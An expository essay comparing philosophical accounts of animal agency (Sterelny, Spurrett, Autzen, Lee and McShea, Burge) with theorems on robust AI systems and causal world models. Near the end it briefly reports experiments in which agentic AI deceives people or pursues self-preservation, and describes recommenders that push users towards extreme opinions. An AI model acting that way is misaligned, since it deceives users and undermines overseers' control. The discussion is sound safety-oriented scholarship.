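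Ganson's argument seems sound, but it makes representation a poor test of agency. If the firefly's use of a single cue already involves representation, an animal that uses five cues does not gain representation from the other four.

### The place of desire

Sterelny counts an animal as an intentional agent only if it has both beliefs and preferences, and he thinks the two can evolve separately. An animal could have belief-like states but choose what to do by a simple, built-in ranking of drives such as thirst and hunger.

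Sterelny's reason, as Spurrett reports it, is that the parts of one body share an interest in its survival. They gain nothing by deceiving each other, so signals of need should become clear and trustworthy. The environment inside the body is therefore transparent, and simple detection is usually good enough. Preferences, in Sterelny's sense, involve representing a goal in the outside world and working out how to reach it. He finds this in only a few species, and thinks even humans do it incompletely.

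Spurrett disputes each step of this argument. Signals can be ambiguous without deception, so the inside of the body can be translucent. Artificial sweeteners, for example, set off receptors for sugar. Temperature is hard to register too, because the mix of receptors varies over the skin. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for each warm one, the cheeks about four, and the lips almost no cold receptors. A body that combines these signals is robustly tracking one of its own states.

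A clear signal of need would also not determine what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and each option has its own drawbacks and risks. Spurrett thinks the animal needs a general sensitivity to reward so that it can rank the available actions. He regards this ranking as the core of desire, and planning as a further ability that depends mainly on better representations.

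Papineau also doubts that drives and preferences differ in kind. Sterelny counts the ability to acquire new wants as an advantage of preferences. But an animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark, and many birds and mammals can learn this way.

How much tracking contributes to agency depends on who is right in this dispute. If Spurrett is right, an animal could become more of an agent by better tracking its own needs and the returns from its actions, which is different from tracking eggs. More cues about an egg may improve a warbler's estimate of what ejecting it would achieve, but they don't give the bird a way to weigh ejecting against feeding or hiding.

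### Error rates and decoupling

Sterelny also proposed a link between decoupling and reliability. He thought selection would tolerate errors that do little harm only while a state controlled one behaviour. The more behaviours a state can guide, the less reason there is to reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other, so selection should favour reliability overall. If this is correct, animals with decoupled states should tend to evolve better tracking, often by using more cues.

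Autzen tested both parts of the proposal with a model of an animal that may or may not be facing a predator. He compared two mechanisms, which one could call calm and jumpy. The calm one gives a false alarm in 5 percent of safe situations and misses 10 percent of predators. The jumpy one has these rates the other way round. A correct response is worth 1 unit of fitness, a false alarm 0.5 and a miss 0.1. If *p* is the probability of a predator, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, average fitness is

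*1 − 0.9 · p · m − 0.5 · (1 − p) · f*

The 0.9 and 0.5 are the fitness lost by each kind of error.

| How often a predator is present | Calm mechanism | Jumpy mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of the time | 0.943 | 0.953 |
| 1 percent of the time | 0.974 | 0.950 |

The jumpy mechanism does better when predators are common and the calm one does better when they are rare, even if the harm from each kind of error stays the same. The jumpy mechanism avoids 5 misses in every 100 encounters with a predator but adds 5 false alarms in every 100 safe situations. It is therefore better only if 0.9*p* is greater than 0.5(1 − *p*), which means that a predator must be present at least 36 percent of the time. Similarly, reed warblers benefit from rejecting a well-matched egg only when parasitism is common enough.

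How harmful each kind of error is is therefore not enough to determine which mechanism selection favours, unless predators are present exactly half the time. How often predators are present also affects how often an alarm is correct. With the calm mechanism, about 15 percent of alarms are correct if predators are present 1 percent of the time, and about 95 percent are if predators are present half the time.

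For the second part of Sterelny's proposal, Autzen defines one mechanism as more reliable than another if it has a lower rate of one error and no higher rate of the other. Neither the calm nor the jumpy mechanism is more reliable than its rival by this definition. He then weakens the link between the registered state and behaviour by letting other information influence what the animal does.

Let *a* be the probability that the animal takes evasive action when it has registered a predator, and *b* the probability that it does so when it has not. With the same payoffs, lowering the miss rate by *d* raises fitness by

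*0.9 · p · d · (a − b)*

This gain is positive whenever registering a predator makes evasion more likely, so selection favours the more reliable mechanism, which is Autzen's partial defence of Sterelny. But in this model, loosening the link weakens selection for reliability. The gain is largest when the link is tight, with *a* equal to 1 and *b* equal to 0. It is half as large if *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3, and it disappears if *a* and *b* are equal.

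The model leaves out part of Sterelny's reasoning. It divides behaviours into evasive and non-evasive and gives every behaviour in a group the same payoff, so it cannot represent a false alarm that does little harm for one purpose but a lot for another. Having several purposes might reduce the imbalance between false alarms and misses, but would remove it only if both errors happened to do equal harm overall. A warbler might use the same registered state to decide whether to eject an egg and whether to guard its nest. It would still do better to avoid false alarms more than misses if wrongly ejecting its own eggs did the most harm.

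### Goal-directedness and primitive agency

Some accounts make robustness itself the mark of purposeful behaviour, without requiring beliefs. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure two properties that philosophers have long associated with pursuing a goal. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is the ability to find such a path from different starting points. A homing torpedo has both, since it can correct its course after a distraction and reach its target from many directions. They define persistence as

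*(G/N − R) / (1 − R)*

where *G* is the number of moves towards the goal, *N* is the number of all moves, and *R* is the share that would be towards the goal by chance. An animal that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0. Plasticity is 1 divided by the average increase in path length for each unit of extra starting distance, so an animal that always goes straight to the goal also scores 1.

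Lee and McShea measured persistence and plasticity in *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards a chemical and in a person using one finger to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The bacteria's persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel, but their plasticity was 0.50 or 0.71, depending on where the researchers placed the goal line. The person was more persistent (0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances) but had a plasticity of 0.18. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison between species, but the results show that both properties come in degrees and that one can be high while the other is low.

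They do not offer a score above which something has a goal. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) likewise treats persistence and plasticity as typical signs of goal-directedness rather than as a definition. He thinks the guidance nearly always comes from a larger external field. For example, a sea turtle pushed off course by a current uses the earth's magnetic field to find its way back to the beach where it hatched. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2024) argue that explanations of goal-directed systems need both such fields and internal mechanisms.

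This notion is much broader than agency. McShea argues that most of the large-scale evolutionary trends biologists have proposed would count as goal-directed to some degree. A ball rolling around a bowl also returns to its course towards the bottom if nudged, and it can start from anywhere on the rim. The philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the ball by requiring an independent mechanism that does more than follow natural laws. McShea objects that there is no principled way to draw that line, because an engine's speed regulator follows natural laws too. Without some other restriction, high persistence and plasticity are weak evidence of agency.

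The philosopher Tyler Burge restricts agency differently in his 2009 and 2010 work on primitive agency. The behaviour must be something the whole organism does, in a coordinated way that serves its needs, and not just a process in one of its parts, such as digestion. A single-celled organism swimming towards food can therefore be an agent. Primitive agency needs no representation, which Burge thinks arises later, with perception. His threshold is far lower than Sterelny's, and it depends on what produces the behaviour rather than on how hard the behaviour is to disrupt.

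### Two imagined warblers

Suppose two warblers differ only in how they decide whether to eject an egg. One uses the egg's background colour. The other combines the egg's colour, spotting and size with when it appeared and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. In both birds, the resulting state leads only to ejection.

| Account | Is the five-cue warbler more of an agent? |
|---|---|
| Sterelny | No. It tracks eggs more robustly, but the state still controls only one behaviour, and the bird gains no preferences. |
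| Papineau | No. In neither bird does the state guide different behaviour under different motives. |
| Christensen | No. Nearly all animals have decoupled states somewhere, and having them is not the same as having beliefs. |
| Spurrett | No. The extra cues do not improve the way it ranks ejecting against other actions. |
| Lee and McShea | It is more goal-directed if its ejections more often remove the cuckoo's egg. |
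| Burge | No. Ejecting an egg is an action of the whole bird in both cases. |

Autzen's model is about fitness, not agency. If the five-cue warbler accepts fewer cuckoo eggs and also ejects fewer of its own, selection favours it however common parasitism is, provided that using the extra cues takes little effort. If it catches more cuckoo eggs only by ejecting more of its own, the one-cue warbler may do better where cuckoos are rare.

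The persistence measure can be applied to a nest with three warbler eggs and one cuckoo egg. An ejection counts as a move towards the goal if it removes the cuckoo egg. A bird that ejected an egg at random would be right a quarter of the time, so *R* is 0.25. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Cuckoo's egg | One-cue warbler picks it | Persistence | Five-cue warbler picks it | Persistence |
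|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong colour | 55 percent | 0.4 | 85 percent | 0.8 |
| Right colour | 25 percent | 0 | 70 percent | 0.6 |

Plasticity is harder to apply because Lee and McShea's measure requires cases that start at different distances from the goal, and all nests with one cuckoo egg are the same distance from it, one correct ejection away.

The persistence scores also depend on which goal the observer assumes the bird has. If the one-cue warbler's goal were assumed to be a clutch without oddly coloured eggs, it could score close to 1 while keeping every cuckoo egg of the right colour. The scores measure how consistently the birds approach a goal that the observer has chosen, so a high score does not show that the birds themselves have that goal.

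There is a better argument that the five-cue warbler differs in what it represents. Ganson describes, but rejects, a common requirement that a representation must not depend on any specific stimulus. The five-cue warbler comes closer to meeting this requirement because different cues can put the bird in the same state. In one nest the cue may be an odd colour, and in another it may be odd spots together with a sighting of a cuckoo. Both indicate a cuckoo's egg, so it is more natural to say that the bird registers a foreign egg than a colour. This is a real difference in the content of the bird's state, but the bird still has the same single use for that state.

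Suppose a third warbler detects odd eggs by colour alone, but eats them when it is hungry and ejects them when it is not. The state that registers an odd egg is decoupled by Papineau's test, so on his account this warbler is closer to having beliefs than the five-cue warbler is. Yet a cuckoo that lays an egg of the right colour will deceive it every time. Sterelny expects animals like this to be rare, because each mistake can mislead them in more than one activity.

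## Whether robustness makes an AI system more of an agent

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a system that keeps making good decisions across a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model predicts what happens when somebody changes something, as well as what usually occurs together. An agent needs such predictions to choose actions by their effects, but the proof also covers systems that only predict, so robustness does not by itself show that a system is partway to agency.

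### What a robust system must have learned

In the theorem, the environment is a set of variables with causal links between them. The system observes some of these variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the environment. For a bird classifier, the decision is the label, and the utility is higher when the label is right.

In the theorem, a distribution shift is a change that someone makes to one or more variables, such as fixing a variable at one value or moving an object. Richens and Everitt give the moved objects in the experiments by Shah and colleagues as an example. A shift can also be a mixture of changes, such as one that happens 30 percent of the time and another that happens 70 percent of the time. The system knows which shift has taken place. Its regret is the best average utility possible under that shift minus the average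 utility it gets.

If the regret is zero under every such shift, an observer can work out a causal model from the system's decisions alone. The model includes every variable that influences the utility, even those the system never observes. If the regret is at most *δ*, the observer gets an approximate model that may omit weak causal links. The model's errors grow in proportion to *δ* when *δ* is small.

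The proof assumes that no single decision rule is best in every version of the environment, since otherwise a system could be robust by following that rule without any information about the environment. It also assumes that the decision does not affect anything in the environment that influences the utility. Classification meets this condition because labelling an X-ray does not change the patient's lungs, but CoinRun does not because each move changes the agent's position. The original theorem therefore covers pure predictors but not most of the systems that engineers call agents.

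Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) work through a small example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, and its numbers can also be applied to a program that only predicts. Suppose the program predicts each day whether a lawn will be wet or dry, and scores a point if it is right. The lawn is dry on 70 percent of days when the sprinkler is off and on 10 percent of days when it is on. An observer who knows neither figure can work out both from the program's predictions.

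The observer tells the program that someone will turn the sprinkler off with probability *q* and otherwise soak the lawn with a hose. The probability of a dry lawn is then 0.7*q*. A program with no regret switches its answer from "wet" to "dry" when this probability reaches 0.5, at *q* = 5/7. The observer can then divide 0.5 by 5/7 to get 0.7, the first unknown figure.

For the second figure, someone turns the sprinkler on with probability *q* and otherwise dries the lawn completely. The probability of a wet lawn is 0.9*q*, so the program switches from "dry" to "wet" at *q* = 5/9. This means that when the sprinkler is on, the lawn is wet with probability 0.9 and dry with probability 0.1. Since 0.7 and 0.1 differ, the program's answers imply that the sprinkler affects the lawn.

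A neighbour's sprinkler that runs on the same days would also predict the state of the lawn, but turning it on or off would not affect the lawn, so the same calculations would give the same probability for both settings. A program that used the neighbour's sprinkler as a shortcut would switch at the wrong points and lose utility.

A small regret makes the result less precise. Both answers do almost equally well near the switching point, so a program with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between *q* = 0.68 and *q* = 0.75. The observer would then estimate the first figure at between 67 and 74 percent.

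The theorem also limits what remedies for shortcut learning can achieve. The same training data can often arise from different causal models, such as one where *x* causes *y* and another where *y* causes *x*, and more data of the same kind is not enough to tell which model is right. A network trained on such data cannot be robust to every shift unless it also has data from changed settings or its developers make further assumptions.

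### Whether the model is really in the system

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, welcomes the proof but calls the term "world model" misleading. The theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from a system's behaviour, but does not show that the system contains a part that works as one. The lawn program could in principle be a long list that pairs situations with answers. The post compares the result with a well-known theorem about betting. If a person's bets are consistent enough, an economist can calculate how much the person values each outcome, but the person's brain need not perform that calculation.

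Another objection in the post is that the system learns of each shift from outside the modelled world, whereas a real system has to detect changes with its own sensors. Richens and Everitt answer in a footnote that coping with an unannounced change is harder than coping with an announced one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. This is correct, but the theorem's condition is harder to meet in practice, when changes are unannounced, because no system can adjust to a change that leaves all its inputs the same.

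None of the networks in the earlier cases comes close to meeting that condition. A driving system that combines camera, lidar and radar may keep working in snow or after a sensor fails, but still miss a cone with an altered shape. Its robustness to a few shifts may be evidence that it has learned some causal relations, but the theorem does not guarantee that it has learned a full causal model.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

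Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that the result also holds when a system's actions affect its environment (*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, 2025). Richens, Abel and colleagues reached a related conclusion about agents that face new goals in an unchanging environment (*General agents contain world models*, 2025).

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

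*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

The table gives this maximum error when *P* is 0.7.

| Longest goal | Agent with *δ* = 0.1 | Agent with *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 subgoals | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 subgoals | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 subgoals | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The length of the goals matters much more here than the success rate. An agent that does only half as well as possible on very long tasks must still have learned its environment accurately.

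For example, a robot might be pushing a door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. The observer offers it a choice of two goals for the next ten pushes, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. The door has a 35 percent chance of opening at most six times and a 62 percent chance of opening at most seven times. A perfect agent chooses the more likely goal, so it chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is six and "at most *r*" when *r* is seven. From this change, the observer can infer that the door opens on between about 65 and 74 percent of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range.

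The result does not hold for agents whose goals all concern the next state. To get through one of two doors on the first try, a robot needs to know which door opens more often, but not how often either opens. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing definite about these probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is perfect.

The 2025 proof assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. An agent that randomises must still learn its environment, at least if *δ* is below one half, although randomising makes the observer's estimate less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the earlier theorem required.

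Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses its model, for example to plan. They also point out that, combined with the earlier theorem, it implies that coping with changes to an environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. If two variables always change together, an agent with many goals can treat them as a pair, but a system that has to cope when someone alters only one of them must know which causes the other. A predictor that never acts could therefore need a richer causal model than an agent with thousands of goals, so how much a system knows can vary separately from how much of an agent it is.

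The paper also suggests that its result could replace theories that attribute the evolution of complex cognition to particular pressures, such as social complexity. That would count against Sterelny, who gives competition and predation a central role. But the theorem only specifies what an animal must know if it can reach many distant goals. It does not explain why some animals came to need that ability and others did not.

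### Tests of agency for AI

On most accounts, a system needs more than a causal model to be an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) roughly count a system as an agent if it would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

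Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time. If it chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75 percent of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left, so it passes the test.

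A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone altered the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. A trained policy generally fails once its weights are fixed, but the policy and its training process together count as an agent.

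A robust predictor need not pass this test. If the lawn program were an agent in this sense, it would reverse its answers when told that only wrong answers now earn points. But the theorem about robust systems covers changes to the environment, not changes to how decisions are scored, so a program could be perfectly robust in the theorem's sense and keep giving the right answers.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, are not. Both kinds of system learn to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough for agency by Dretske's criteria. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to what an output helps to achieve. According to Butlin, it produces systems that do well over a whole episode by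 exploiting the effects of their outputs on what they observe next. Jumping over a pit, for example, brings the CoinRun agent no reward in itself and is useful only because it keeps the agent in the game.

Other accounts don't draw a single line between agents and non-agents. Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, profiles each system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also suggests describing agency along several dimensions instead of looking for one canonical definition.

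Robustness is not one of Dung's dimensions, but *Agency from a causal perspective*, another Alignment Forum post, includes the robustness of a system's adaptation among its eight dimensions. Of these accounts, it most clearly supports the view that robustness can add to agency directly. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that an agent's essential property is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A model of sprinklers and lawns would meet this requirement only if it also covered the system's own possible actions.

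### The view that algorithms cannot be agents

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that no algorithm has agency in the way living things do. An organism continually makes and repairs its own parts. Its main goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium that swims towards food is therefore an agent, even though it has no thoughts or intentions. An algorithm, by contrast, works towards targets that people supply.

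Jaeger adds that organisms have no separation between software and hardware, and that they live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, while algorithms operate in a small world of well-defined data. His large world resembles Sterelny's translucent and hostile environments. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also conclude that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because their objectives are rigid and pre-programmed.

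The CoinRun agent is a difficult case for this argument. Its developers rewarded it for reaching the coin, yet it headed for the end of the level, a target nobody had specified. Jaeger could reply that the target came from the training levels, which people also made, and that the agent did not set it itself. The reply is reasonable, but it makes his criterion depend on where a goal came from and not on how a system behaves. A system could then become far more robust, skilled and effective at pursuing a harmful target without becoming any more of an agent.

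### Four systems compared

The table applies these tests to a bird classifier that relies on the background, a driving detector that combines several sensors, and two CoinRun agents, one trained with the coin always at the end of the level and the other with the coin in random places. The verdicts are inferences from each criterion.

| Test | Bird classifier | Combined detector | CoinRun, coin at the end | CoinRun, coin in random places |
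|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, fixed weights | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues, with training | Probably an agent | Probably an agent | An agent | An agent |
| Butlin | Not an agent | Not an agent | An agent | An agent |
| Dung | Low on all dimensions | Low on all dimensions | Some goal-directedness, acts directly in the game | Much the same, with a different goal |
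| Jaeger | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |

With fixed weights, the agent trained with coins in random places takes a different route when the coin moves, but this does not show that it passes the causal test, because the coin's position is part of its policy's input and the policy stays the same. A proper test would change what the actions do, for instance by swapping the left and right controls. Both agents would presumably keep choosing the same actions and move the wrong way. If training is included, both would learn the new controls. The two detectors probably also pass if training is included, since changing the loss would lead training to produce a different network.

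The combined detector is no more of an agent than the one-cue classifier on any of the tests. Extra sensors help it locate cars in snow, but its output is still a list of objects. Placing the coin randomly changes what the CoinRun agent pursues, but not its results on the tests. Where the tests do distinguish among the four systems, they separate the two detectors from the two game players. That difference depends on whether a system learned from the consequences of its own actions, not on how many cues it uses.

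Each of the two CoinRun agents adapts robustly when judged by its own apparent goal. One can find the coin anywhere, and the other copes equally well with new arrangements of pits and saws on its way to the end of the level. An account that counts robust adaptation as a dimension of agency might still rank them differently because of the first agent's ability to find the coin. The same problem arises with Lee and McShea's measure of persistence.

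### Accurate predictors without goals

If a system can know a great deal without being an agent, developers might be able to build useful AI that has no goals. Bengio and colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They are concerned that the leading AI companies are focusing on systems that plan and act for themselves. Experiments have shown that such systems may deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. The alternative, called Scientist AI, would be a non-agentic system that helps researchers and acts as a guardrail against agents that others build. For example, it could estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm.

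The theorem about robust systems gives this proposal some support, because it does not require a system with an accurate causal model to influence the world. But it also points to a difficulty, which is that a system that only observes may be unable to tell which causal model is right when several fit its observations. People could run the necessary experiments and give it the results, as scientists do for each other. This would probably be slower than letting an agent run its own experiments, so a developer in a hurry would have a reason to choose the agent.

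A more serious objection is that very little has to be added to a good predictor to make it an agent. Richens and Everitt proved that a causal model of an environment is enough to find the best decision for any objective in that environment, without further data. Suppose a second program, only a few lines long, has the objective of keeping the lawn dry. It uses the lawn program to predict what would happen with the sprinkler on and with it off, and picks the setting that makes a dry lawn more likely.

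Together, the two programs pass the causal test even though the predictor's weights are fixed. If someone tells them that the switch has been reversed, the predictor changes its forecasts and the second program picks the other setting. The CoinRun agents could not do this without more training. A robust predictor is therefore not an agent, but it supplies most of what a flexible agent needs. The better the predictor handles changes, the more flexible that agent can be.

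Developers are already working on this combination. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes growing interest, particularly in robotics, in agents that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to guide their actions. The paper is good evidence that people want to turn predictive models into agents, but it is not evidence that a predictor would develop goals without anyone adding them.

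The case for spontaneous emergence is weaker. Richens and colleagues cite studies in which agents without a built-in world model seem to have learned one, and in some cases to have begun planning with it. But these systems already had tasks to perform. The theorems show that competence at many goals requires a world model, not that a world model leads to goals.

A predictor can still affect the world through its answers. Richens and Everitt count text generation as a task in which decisions do not affect the environment, but only if the output stays out of the training data. Suppose a system forecasts a rice shortage, people rush to buy rice, and the resulting shortage enters the next training set. Supervised learning would not reward the system for causing the shortage, so the system would still not be an agent on Butlin's account. However, if developers repeatedly kept the version with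 the best record, they could end up selecting for self-fulfilling forecasts.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar oversight in the design of content recommendation systems. Such a system may gain clicks by pushing users towards more extreme and predictable opinions. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with a model predicting them from the user's original opinions. But developers usually build such models from past clicks, which partly reflect how earlier recommendations changed users' opinions. The system's policy could then still depend on how its content influences opinions. Replacing an outcome with a prediction does not remove the incentive if the prediction carries the same information.

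Richens and colleagues suggest a different way to use their result for safety, by extracting a world model from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is also when the agent's mistakes could do the most harm. So far they have tested the extraction only in small random environments with 20 states and five actions. The extracted model's average error was low even though the agent failed completely at some goals. Unlike Scientist AI, this approach requires someone to build the agent first. It also recovers how the environment works, which may differ from what the agent has learned about it.
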